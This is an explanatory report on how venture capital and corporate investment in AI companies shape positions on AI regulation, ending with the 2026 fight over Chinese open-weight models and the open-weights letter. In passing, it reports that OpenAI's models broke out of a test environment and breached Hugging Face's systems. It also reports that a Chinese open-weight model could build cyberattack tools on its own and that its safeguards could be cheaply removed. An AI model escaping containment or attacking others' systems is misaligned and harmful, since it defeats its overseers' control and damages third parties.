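# How venture capital and investor networks shape AI policy positions

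## Venture capital, the AI industry and the government decisions at stake

Venture capital firms invest other people's money in young private companies in exchange for shares. In the United States, more than half of the money in venture deals has gone to artificial intelligence companies each year since 2024. Some venture investors also lobby legislators, fund election campaigns, advise governments or hold public office. Governments are deciding how to regulate AI and which countries may buy or sell it, and their decisions raise or lower the value of these investors' holdings. An investor's stake in a company may therefore shape their view of a law, and that view may shape the law, though the second effect is much harder to show.

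### How a venture fund earns money

A venture firm raises a fund from outside investors, called limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments, insurers and wealthy families. The firm's own partners choose the companies, make most of their investments in the first few years, and aim to return the money after about ten. The firm charges an annual management fee, typically around 2 percent of the fund, which covers salaries and rent regardless of how the investments perform. The partners also receive carried interest, usually about a fifth of the fund's profits.

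Those profits depend on very few companies. A hypothetical fund, ignoring fees, puts $5 million into each of 20 startups. Twelve fail and return nothing, seven return their original $5 million, and one grows sixtyfold and returns $300 million. The fund has turned $100 million into $335 million, and the partners' fifth of the $235 million profit is $47 million. Without the one winner, the fund would have got back only $35 million and the partners would have earned no carried interest. Investors call this pattern the power law, and it is why they will pay for years of losses at a company that might become enormous.

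A fund's gains stay on paper until it has an exit, meaning that another company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. Exits have been scarce. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly survey by the data company PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (the industry's US trade body), counted 945 private companies valued at $1 billion or more at the end of June 2026, together worth $5.3 trillion. The listing of the rocket company SpaceX at $1.7 trillion made up more than three quarters of all exit value in the first half of the year. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading independent AI developers, had filed confidentially to list, with last private valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion respectively. Many funds own no shares in any of these three companies.

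Venture fundraising has also become concentrated. Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Founders Fund raised 48 percent of all US venture fund money in that half-year, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Fund partners also have at least one interest in Washington unrelated to AI. Federal law taxes most carried interest as investment gain, at lower rates than salary, and the trade body's policy page still lists a change to this tax treatment as an active risk.

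### Corporate investors

Corporate venture capital is investment in startups by an operating company such as Nvidia, Amazon or Google. The money comes from the parent company, so no outside investors expect it back after ten years, and the parent usually wants something besides a return. A cloud company that buys into an AI developer may gain a large customer for its servers. The developer gets computing power and a sales channel along with the cash, but risks its shareholder later demanding exclusivity or becoming a competitor. GoingVC's *Corporate Venture Capital and the Concentration of AI Capital* (2026), an article by a training company and so a weak source, says the label is now used loosely. It cites a former head of Microsoft's venture arm, who told PitchBook that top executives increasingly make the largest AI investments themselves, outside any venture unit.

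Corporate investors contributed to nearly half of US venture deal value between 2014 and 2024, according to Axios (2025). Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI Pits LLM Giants*, reported PitchBook's finding that corporate venture capital accounted for almost 90 percent of venture investment in AI firms in 2026 up to July. A decade earlier, its share was less than half.

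The 90 percent figure is best read as the share of money in rounds that at least one corporate investor joined. PitchBook has described the same trend as corporate "participation" in funding rounds, which rose from 54.3 percent of US AI deal value in 2022 to 74.7 percent in the first part of 2025. This measure counts the whole round, so if Nvidia puts $1 billion into a $20 billion round and ordinary funds supply the rest, all $20 billion is counted. Corporate investors' share of the cash is smaller, but these figures don't show by how much. Weber and Renbarger's total for Nvidia, $189 billion for 2026 alone, probably also counts whole rounds. Taken literally, it would be more than half of the $355.9 billion that US AI companies raised in the first half of the year.

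Corporate investors joined only 21.1 percent of all US venture capital deals in the first half of 2026, the lowest share in ten years, yet those deals accounted for 82.6 percent of total deal value. These investors are buying into a few giant rounds and not investing in most startups.

Nvidia has the most complicated position. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, places the chip company at the centre of "circular" deals, in which it is a supplier, customer and partner to every big cloud company, and sometimes a competitor. Some of the money Nvidia invests in AI companies comes back as orders for its chips. In *Can Nvidia keep writing AI's checks without Jensen Huang?*, Thorne (2026) called Nvidia the AI industry's biggest source of capital and warned in November that a leadership vacuum and federal investigations threatened it.

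### The layers of the AI industry

An investor's interest in a given rule depends heavily on where in the industry the money sits. Five layers matter here.

| Layer | Examples | How it earns money | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras | Sells processors and the equipment around them | Design, contract manufacturing |
| Cloud and hosting | Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Baseten | Rents out computing power, or runs models for customers | Chips, buildings, electricity |
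| Closed-model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | Sells subscriptions and metered access | Computing power, researchers |
| Open-weight developers | Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Mistral | Sells access to its own hosted copy, or custom work | Computing power, researchers |
| Application startups | Cursor, Replit | Sells software built on AI models | Access to models |

Some companies appear in several rows. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out servers, develops closed models and runs an active venture arm. But one layer's revenue is generally the next layer's cost. A coding startup such as Cursor, which SpaceX agreed in 2026 to buy for $60 billion, pays for the models its product runs on and keeps what is left of its customers' fees.

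Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or a licensed host. The developer spends heavily on training before the first sale and comparatively little on each answer afterwards. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, reasoned that average cost therefore falls as use grows, so the market for the most capable models tends towards a few producers, while competition among models just behind them stays fierce. A closed developer has to charge enough above its running costs to recover its training costs, which it can do only while customers lack a good, cheaper alternative.

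An open-weight model can be that alternative. Anyone can download, run and modify its weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine the model's behaviour. The training data and code often stay private, which is why "open source" is a loose name for such a model. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall them, and any host may sell the same model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 with a promise to publish the weights, has 2.8 trillion of them and needs powerful hardware to run. Most users of such a model will pay a hosting company like Baseten or Fireworks, or a router like OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many models. Weber and Renbarger put Kimi K3's price at about a third of that of its leading American rivals.

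Some developers give away models that are expensive to train because they hope to sell services around them. Others make their money from another business. Meta, which released its Llama 2 model free for commercial use in 2023, earns most of its revenue from advertising.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which transfers part of the strong model's ability at a fraction of the original expense. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that Alpaca, an open model, had been trained on a closed model's outputs. Distillation became a diplomatic matter in July 2026, when US officials promised to investigate whether Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models.

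### The decisions that move these companies' value

Liability and testing rules determine who pays when a model causes harm and what a developer must check before release. They affect the developers of the largest models first, but a rule drafted to cover anyone who modifies or hosts a model would also burden much smaller companies.

Preemption occurs when a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same subject. The bipartisan Great American AI Act, before Congress in mid-2026, would set federal guardrails and temporarily override state AI laws. The venture trade body called preemption central for startups facing different rules in different states, but the bill drew immediate objections over civil rights and preemption.

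Governments can limit foreign models by banning them outright, sanctioning a developer, or issuing warnings that make customers nervous about legal trouble. Any of these would protect closed-model developers from cheap competition and raise costs for companies that build on Chinese models, which helps explain why more than 200 startups and investors organised letters against a ban.

Export controls, which are government limits on selling specified goods or technology abroad, shrink the market for American chips. They may also slow foreign rivals of American model developers, so the same control can cost chipmakers money while protecting model developers. Limits on investment abroad affect venture firms more directly because they restrict which Chinese AI and chip companies an American fund may buy into. A US government committee also reviews foreign investment in American companies, and the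 trade body has followed a proposal to fast-track known investors through that review.

Finally, procurement matters because governments can be very large customers for AI, and their purchasing terms determine whether a young company can compete for a contract. In 2026, federal policy was moving towards faster purchases of commercial products and closer ties between the Defense Department and venture-backed makers of AI and autonomous systems.

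### What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture is the steering of public rules towards the interests of the industry they govern. Most discussions of it start with the University of Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly to their benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, power over substitutes and complements, and price-fixing. Subsidies are often the least attractive because every newcomer can claim a share, whereas a barrier to entry keeps the gain among existing firms. His example of substitutes and complements was butter producers, who would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. An open-weight model is a substitute for a closed-model developer's product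 and a complement to a hosting company's services.

Stigler argued that a minority can get its way because it is better organised. A rule that costs each consumer a few dollars gives no consumer a reason to study it, but the few firms that gain millions have a strong reason to act. They do so through lobbying, campaign finance and jobs for politicians after they leave office (ProMarket, 2021). Large firms do not fully control the result, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the US oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners received allowances worth 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Large investors therefore have a reason to argue in the name of small companies.

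Stigler's theory is broader than his evidence supports. He found that American states in the early 1930s set stricter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed most with railways. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, reply that states with long hauls may simply be thinly populated, so heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. They also note that industries fought environmental and consumer rules and lost, and that airlines and trucking were deregulated within a decade of Stigler's article. Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory, later offered a milder version. As Conversable Economist (2022) summarises it, drug-safety and banking rules may benefit the public and still favour big firms, which can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones.

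People often confuse lobbying, bribery and capture. Lobbying is a legal attempt to persuade officials. Opposing sides do it at the same time, and it frequently fails. Bribery is a crime in which an official takes something of value in return for an official act. A separate federal conflict-of-interest law covers officials whose own holdings are at stake. Capture refers to an outcome, and it can happen without anyone breaking a law, for instance when an agency hears only from the industry. Showing that a firm lobbied for a rule and profits from it is therefore not enough to prove capture. There must also be reason to think that officials would have decided otherwise without the industry's pressure, and that the public was worse off.

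## How an investment turns into a policy preference

A rule affects an investor's income by changing the value of the companies the investor's fund owns. It raises or lowers a company's costs, or lets in or shuts out a competitor, which changes the company's expected profits and the price a buyer would pay for it. A fund that owns part of the company gains or loses in proportion to its stake. If the fund is in profit overall, the partners' carried interest rises or falls by about a fifth of that gain or loss.

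A fund owns many companies, and one rule can help some and hurt others. The rule's effect on the fund is therefore a sum over the portfolio:

**ΔF = Σ sᵢ × ΔVᵢ**

Here ΔF is the change in the fund's value, sᵢ is the share of company *i* that the fund owns, and ΔVᵢ is the change in that company's value caused by the rule. The partners have a financial reason to support the rule if ΔF is positive and to oppose it if ΔF is negative. Few partners are likely to write this sum down, but a partner who sits on startups' boards will hear which rules worry those companies.

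### A ban on open-weight models in numbers

In this illustrative example, a startup has $10 million in yearly revenue and spends $2 million of it on open-weight models, which leaves a gross profit of $8 million. A ban on those models then forces it to use closed models at three times the price, roughly the gap that Weber and Renbarger reported between Kimi K3 and its leading American rivals. The startup now pays $6 million, and its gross profit falls to $4 million. If buyers value such companies at ten times gross profit, its value drops from $80 million to $40 million. A fund that owns 15 percent of the startup loses $6 million.

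The same fund owns 0.1 percent of a closed lab worth $900 billion, a stake of $900 million. If the ban raises the lab's value by 1 percent, the fund gains $9 million and comes out $3 million ahead. But if the fund holds twenty such startups, it loses $120 million on them, and the lab's value would have to rise by about 13 percent to make up for it. The preferred policy depends on the mix of holdings:

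| The fund's holdings | Loss on startups | Gain for each 1 percent rise in the lab's value | Rise in the lab's value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 startup, 0.1 percent of the lab | $6 million | $9 million | 0.7 percent |
| 20 startups, 0.1 percent of the lab | $120 million | $9 million | 13.3 percent |
| 20 startups, 1 percent of the lab | $120 million | $90 million | 1.3 percent |
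| 20 startups, none of the lab | $120 million | None | The fund always loses |

New customers alone probably wouldn't lift a lab's value by 13 percent after a ban. At ten times gross profit, a $120 billion rise requires $12 billion more profit a year, which is what 2,000 of these startups would bring if they moved their entire bills to one lab and cost it nothing to serve. The lab's existing customers matter more, because a ban means the lab doesn't have to cut its prices to match cheap rivals. OpenAI (2026) reported revenue of $2 billion a month when it raised money at an $852 billion valuation in March, so investors were paying about 35 times yearly revenue. If that multiple stayed constant, a lasting 10 percent price cut would reduce the company's value by about 10 percent unless lower prices brought in more business.

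The example probably overstates the harm to startups. They could pass some of the extra cost on to their customers. If they passed on half, the fund's loss on twenty startups would fall to $60 million and the break-even would rise to under 7 percent. American and European open-weight models would also still be available if the ban covered only Chinese models.

Still, the direction of the effect is fairly clear for investors who mostly own application startups. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, applied the same reasoning to Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Most startups cannot afford to train a large model. If governments restrict open weights, each application startup needs more capital to make the same progress, and its investors have fewer chances to sell their stakes.

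### Compliance costs and liability

Many proposed AI rules would leave every model on the market but require paperwork, testing or audits. Much of the cost of complying is fixed, so it hardly grows with the size of the company. A cost of $1 million a year would take an eighth of the example startup's gross profit, whereas OpenAI took in that much revenue about every twenty minutes in March 2026. If the startup were valued at ten times gross profit, the cost would cut its value by $10 million, and a fund that owned 15 percent of each of twenty such startups would lose $30 million. A fund that held stakes only in the largest developers would barely be affected, and might gain if the rules kept new competitors out.

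The argument that compliance costs burden startups holds for a rule that covers every company. Legislators can avoid the problem by applying the duties only to developers above a certain size or training budget. Startups below that threshold would then pay only indirectly, if developers raised their prices. An investor's complaint about compliance costs is therefore sound only if the investor is right about which companies the bill covers.

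Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz has plenty of reason to complain about European regulation, since he sits on the boards of Mistral, the French open-weight developer, and Black Forest Labs, the German image-model company. Yet in Sifted's *A16z’s Anjney Midha on backing Mistral, Black Forest Labs* (2025), he said that policymakers and regulators were not necessarily the most urgent bottleneck for European startups. This is only one interview, but the EU had already passed a broad AI law when he gave it.

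A law that makes developers pay for harm that users cause would cost open-weight developers more than closed ones, because they have less control over a model after release. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block a customer, fix a fault or withdraw the model. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that capable open-weight models are harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. An open-weight developer's exposure also grows with every copy, though it earns nothing from the copies that other companies run. Its safest response is to publish weaker models or none at all. This would also hurt the hosting companies and application startups that rely on its releases, so a fund holding all of these would lose money on several investments at once.

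Such a law would also affect closed developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Nvidia argued that month that the risks of misuse are not unique to open systems. The accident supports that claim but does not address Amodei's narrower point about recall.

### Why an investor will pay for lobbying when a startup will not

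A startup often won't lobby even when it stands to lose half its value. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, including those who contributed nothing. Each member therefore does better by letting the others pay, so a large group with a strong common interest may do little about it. Olson saw two main ways to overcome this problem. A group can offer its contributors something that others don't get, such as insurance or professional services. Or one member may have so much at stake that it gains even if it pays the whole cost alone.

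A venture firm can be that member. Suppose a $2 million campaign would lower the chance of the ban by three percentage points. The example startup would save, on average, 3 percent of $40 million, or $1.2 million, so it would lose money by paying for the campaign. It would also get the same saving if somebody else paid. The fund with 15 percent of twenty startups would save 3 percent of $120 million, or $3.6 million, so it would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign itself.

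The partners keep only a fifth of the fund's gain, or $720,000, so they would lose money if the $2 million came out of the firm's fee income. They would need about 56 such startups to break even. Only a firm with very broad holdings therefore has a clear reason to pay, which may be part of why so few venture firms lobby heavily.

Andreessen Horowitz has enough AI companies in its portfolio to spread the cost of lobbying widely. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the firm, counts more than 142 of them and $6.24 million in federal lobbying from 2023 to 2025. Even though that total also covers cryptocurrency and other issues, it comes to less than $15,000 a year for each AI company, which would hardly be enough for a startup to hire its own lobbyist.

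Olson's reasoning also applies to funding open-weight models. Everyone who builds on a free model benefits, but whoever financed its training may see little of the gain. American startups are racing to build alternatives to Chinese models while venture investors show little interest, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes* (2026). One of them, Arcee AI, bet most of its remaining cash on a single open-weight model in late 2025. Its chief executive, Mark McQuade, said that almost every top venture firm had turned the company down, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 凤凰网科技's *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026). Nvidia, by contrast, has enough at stake to pay alone because it sells chips to anyone who runs a model. It plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to 吕.

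### What three venture firms own

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) says on its AI page that it invests "at every level of the AI stack." Among closed developers, it co-led OpenAI's March 2026 round, and Elon Musk's xAI (2024), which has since become part of SpaceX, listed it as an investor. Its main open-weight holding is Mistral. In *Investing in Mistral*, the firm argued that AI should be open because a community of outside developers finds faults and makes improvements that no single team could. Midha's other board seats include OpenRouter, a routing service, and LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. According to 20VC's podcast page *Martin Casado on Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2025), a16z partner Martin Casado led the firm's investment in the coding startup Cursor.

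The firm does not publish how much of each company it owns, so this estimate relies on assumptions. Suppose it holds 0.5 percent of OpenAI, worth about $4.3 billion, and that half of its 142 AI companies resemble the example startup. A ban on open weights would cost it about $426 million on those 71 companies, and OpenAI's value would have to rise 10 percent to offset the loss. On these assumptions, the firm should oppose restrictions on open weights, and it does so publicly. The prediction would reverse if its OpenAI stake were much larger or if its startups barely used open models. A general restriction on open weights would hurt Mistral, but a ban on Chinese models would remove some of its toughest competitors.

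At the other extreme, Menlo Ventures held Anthropic shares worth about $25 billion at the offering price when Anthropic went public in November 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. Menlo also finances the Anthology Fund, a $100 million startup programme that Anthropic announced as a joint initiative. Founders can get money from the fund without building on Claude, Anthropic's model, according to Menlo Ventures' *Powering AI Innovation*. Menlo Ventures' *Q3 2025 Anthology Fund Update* lists OpenRouter and Prime Intellect among the fund's successes. Both companies have a business interest in open models.

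Those interests are small next to Menlo's stake in Anthropic. A 1 percent rise in Anthropic's share price is worth $250 million to Menlo, which is two and a half times the size of the Anthology Fund and enough to cover the loss on about 41 of the example startups. The formula therefore predicts that Menlo would welcome almost any limit on open-weight models that raised Anthropic's value even slightly.

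Lightspeed Venture Partners has a stake of about the same size in Anthropic. It led Anthropic's $3.5 billion round in 2025, according to Fenwick, the law firm that represented Lightspeed. But Lightspeed has also invested in Mistral twice, and in *Building with Mistral* it praised the company's ambition to offer a credible open-source alternative to the early language models. A December 2025 release from Lightspeed lists both Anthropic and Mistral among the companies it has supported. Davis Polk's *Lightspeed $9 billion fundraise across six new funds* also lists Reflection AI, an American startup building open-weight models, and xAI has named Lightspeed as an investor.

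A ban on Chinese models would probably help all three of Lightspeed's holdings here, because Anthropic, Mistral and Reflection all compete with them. A limit on all open-weight models would help Anthropic but hurt the other two. If Lightspeed's open-weight holdings were worth a hypothetical $1 billion, a 1 percent rise in its Anthropic stake would outweigh a 25 percent fall in all of them. So Lightspeed is likely to lean towards Anthropic's interest, though less firmly than Menlo.

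| Firm | Closed developers | Open-weight developers | Companies that use or route models | Predicted view of a ban on Chinese models | Predicted view of limits on all open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | OpenAI, xAI | Mistral, Black Forest Labs | Cursor, OpenRouter, many others | Against, unless its OpenAI stake is very large | Against, more strongly |
| Menlo Ventures | Anthropic | Prime Intellect | OpenRouter, WisdomAI, Wispr Flow | For | For, if Anthropic gains |
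| Lightspeed | Anthropic, xAI | Mistral, Reflection AI | Glean, Abridge | For | Leaning for, if Anthropic gains |

### The danger of cheap models for funds heavy in closed labs

Funds like Menlo's can lose money even if governments do nothing, because a good, cheap open-weight model can lower a closed lab's value. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*, published in July 2026, described this as a concentration problem. OpenAI and Anthropic had received more than 60 percent of all venture dollars committed to US startups in the first half of the year. After years of thin payouts, venture firms had persuaded their limited partners to accept this concentration by promising access to companies that would soon list at enormous values. Then Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and large American companies backed open weights. SpaceX, the nearest listed comparison, had fallen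 15 percent below its offering price.

The 60 percent figure probably overstates what venture firms themselves have at risk, because it appears to count whole funding rounds, including OpenAI's, which Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank anchored. The warning also had a poor record. Axios acknowledged that its columnist had suggested in early 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek could be an "extinction-level event" for firms that had bet everything on frontier labs, and that both labs had since greatly increased their revenue. Four months after the July article, Anthropic listed at $83 a share and ended its first week at $88.91, while the Nasdaq index fell 10 percent. At least four venture firms were in line to make at least ten times their money, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*.

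Such gains strengthen the incentive, because an investor with $25 billion of shares in one closed lab has far more to lose from a price war than when it first invested. These investors can press governments for policies, but none of them controls Anthropic or can dictate what it asks for. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, reported that Lightspeed and Menlo each own less than 2 percent of the company and that none of its 400-odd venture investors owns more than 5 percent.

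### Where the formula predicts little

Anthropic's position suggests that a company's apparent financial interests don't always predict its policy preferences. It sells closed models and would seem to gain from any limit on open ones, yet it opposed blanket bans on them in July 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported. One possible reason is that the effect on a closed lab is uncertain. Axios pointed out that restrictions could also raise the cost of AI, slow its adoption and reduce the leading labs' margins. If nobody knows whether the lab's value would rise or fall, its investors have no clear financial preference. A company may also care about its reputation or believe what it argues.

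Whether testing rules for the largest models help or hurt a lab's investors is just as hard to predict. The rules cost a lab money and may delay its releases, but they may burden its rivals more. A Menlo partner who supports such a rule and one who opposes it could both be following the firm's interest, so that interest alone doesn't explain either position.

A venture firm also consists of several funds, and a partner's carried interest usually depends on the funds that the partner works on. Casado, for example, leads a $1.25 billion infrastructure fund at Andreessen Horowitz. A partner who earns from early application startups may want different laws from one who earns from a late OpenAI round, and the formula cannot predict whose view the firm will adopt.

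Finally, once an investor exits a company, it no longer has a financial interest in how policy affects that company. The payments company Stripe has signed a deal to buy OpenRouter, and SpaceX is buying Cursor. Once Andreessen Horowitz has been paid for its stakes in both, it will have less money invested in companies that benefit from cheap open models than it had in July 2026.

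## The 2026 fight over Chinese open-weight models

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, giving American companies a cheap alternative to the best US models, and some US officials wanted to cut off their access to it. On Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 beat most rivals but not OpenAI's GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's Fable, and came first on some coding tasks. Weber and Renbarger gave its price as $0.30 for input and $15 for output, by industry custom per million tokens (fragments of words). The input price looks low beside the output price and may be a discount rate for text that a customer sends repeatedly. Demand grew so fast that Moonshot stopped accepting new customers on 20 July.

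### Plans for a ban

That same day, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most capable Chinese models. Some officials had already tried to do so indirectly in 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and drafted supply-chain rules against their open models. Security officials considered a public warning. The White House considered an order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all these plans. Sriram Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner and prominent opponent of such measures, had left the White House by July 2026.

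An Entity List entry would probably not cut off American access to a lab's models, though Axios described it as effectively doing so. The list restricts what Americans may send to a foreign company, and anyone can download published weights without sending the company anything. The Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was already on the list in July 2026 when Hugging Face used one of its models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. A new entry would work mainly by making companies' lawyers wary of the lab's models.

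The administration then accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model and trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers that US rules keep from Chinese buyers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction companies that steal its intellectual property. Moonshot had not responded when The Next Web covered the allegations in *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House account, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

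### The startups' letters

On 22 July, a new lobby group called the Little Tech Association sent letters to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios. The Next Web reported that nearly 200 startups and investors signed them, while Weber and Renbarger reported more than 200. The signatories, including Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, asked for targeted safeguards. They argued that a broad ban would hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI without stopping the models from spreading.

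Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle and a member of the association, predicted that a ban would mean "hundreds of companies that instantly die". The risk to a company would depend on how much of its revenue it spends on open models. If closed models cost three times as much, a startup that spends more than a third of its revenue on open models would owe more for the replacements than it earns. It would have to raise prices, use less AI or close. A startup that spends a tenth would have to spend another fifth of its revenue, which would be painful but survivable for most. Companies would also need time to switch. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told congressional investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

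Nobody has a reliable count of the startups that depend on Chinese models. The best-known figure comes from Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, who told *The Economist* in 2025 that a startup pitching his firm with an open-source model had about an 80 percent chance of using a Chinese one. People often misquote this as 80 percent of all startups. Casado later said that only 20 to 30 percent of startups used open models at all, which puts the share using Chinese ones at 16 to 24 percent.

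Sequoia, another large venture firm, gives a later and higher estimate in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, which says that most American AI startups seem to use Chinese open weights somewhere in their products or tools. The paper also cites a count of new adaptations of open models, in which the share built on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. The two firms' estimates measure different things, since Sequoia's includes startups that use Qwen for only one minor task. Both firms see many startups, but they also make money from them and benefit if officials believe that a ban would do wide damage.

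### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

Two days after the startups' letters, much larger companies joined in. Huang used his first post on X to share Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with 25 signatories. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026).

The signatories make three economic arguments:

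- Startups, universities and public bodies can build on a capable model without training one or paying top prices for every task.
- Many companies can offer the same model, so they compete on price and service.
- Customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid dependence on one supplier.

Their security argument is more open to dispute. They concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that more outside experts can find faults in a model that is open to inspection. They also say closed models create a few points of failure that outsiders cannot examine.

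They ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared training data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask officials to treat distillation as a normal technique and to deal with unlawful copying through narrow legal and commercial rules.

The letter never mentions China, Moonshot or Kimi K3, so a company could sign it and still want limits on Chinese models, as long as American open-weight models stayed legal. This could be true of the American developers Arcee AI and Reflection AI, which lose customers to Chinese models. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, argued that Chinese models take customers from American open-source developers in general. The signatures of Arcee and Reflection show only that they oppose limits on all open-weight models.

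Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that such a ban would not address his main fears. He is most worried that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that whether American businesses download Chinese models does not affect that risk, and that the most dangerous model might be one the Chinese army never publishes. He also fears that criminals or terrorists will misuse powerful models. In his view, open weights increase that danger, but a ban on business use would not stop such people because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

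Amodei accepts much of the letter, including its points about access and customer control, and agrees that open weights increase competition in at least some uses. He also wants targeted rules on distillation. But he disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine takes years even in the best case.

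Amodei instead proposes keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The testing proposal could still shut Chinese models out of the American market. If Moonshot released a model without the tests, US officials could enforce the requirement only against the American companies that host or use it, which would amount to a ban on that model. Amodei would exempt less capable models, which would protect a startup that trains its own small model but not one that builds on Kimi K3. He acknowledges that testing would work only if it were global and China took part.

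Each side can point to a real case. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in, the security safeguards on commercial closed models blocked its requests to process the attack logs, so it used an open model that it could run itself. This supports the letter's argument about defenders, although developers of closed models could also solve the problem by giving vetted defenders fuller access.

Evidence for Amodei's position has grown since July. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that an American developer had tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model in September. It found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as a model that an American company had judged too dangerous to release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but NIST, the US standards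 agency, separately rated the model the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. The committees estimated that someone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cited public reports that a hacker who breached South Korean banks in the autumn used a tool running on a DeepSeek model. A ban on American business use would not have stopped that hacker, a point Amodei also makes.

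### Who the first 25 signatories were

Several of the 25 names on the list share an owner, so they may not represent 25 separate judgements. The original signatories include three venture investors, Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital and Y Combinator. The table below lists every original signatory and its known investment ties to the others.

| Original signatory | Main activity | Known tie to another original signatory |
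|---|---|---|
| American Innovators Network | Lobby group for startups | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator launched it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Venture capital | Investor in five signatories |
| Arcee AI | Open-weight models | Emergence Capital invested |
| Arena | Rankings of AI models | Andreessen Horowitz invested |
| Black Forest Labs | Image models | Andreessen Horowitz invested |
| Box | Document storage | None known |
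| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | None known |
| Dell Technologies | Computers and servers | None known |
| Emergence Capital | Venture capital | Investor in Arcee AI |
| Hugging Face | Hosting of open models | Nvidia and IBM invested |
| IBM | Business computing, open-weight models | Investor in Hugging Face |
| The Linux Foundation | Non-profit for open-source software | None known |
| Mariana Minerals | Mining and refining | Andreessen Horowitz invested |
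| Meta | Social networks, AI models | None known |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud | Investor in Mistral |
| Mistral | Open-weight models | Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and Microsoft invested |
| Mozilla | Web browser, non-profit parent | None known |
| Nvidia | Chips | Investor in several signatories |
| Palantir | Data software | None known |
| Perplexity | AI search | Nvidia invested |
| Reflection | Open-weight models | Nvidia invested |
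| Replit | Coding tools | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invested |
| ServiceNow | Business software | None known |
| Telnyx | Phone and messaging services | None known |
| Y Combinator | Startup accelerator | Investor in Replit |

Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Arena (called LMArena until 2026). It also led funding rounds for Replit in 2023 and Mariana Minerals in 2025. Replit went through Y Combinator's programme in 2018. Emergence Capital led Arcee AI's round in 2024. The American Innovators Network began in 2025.

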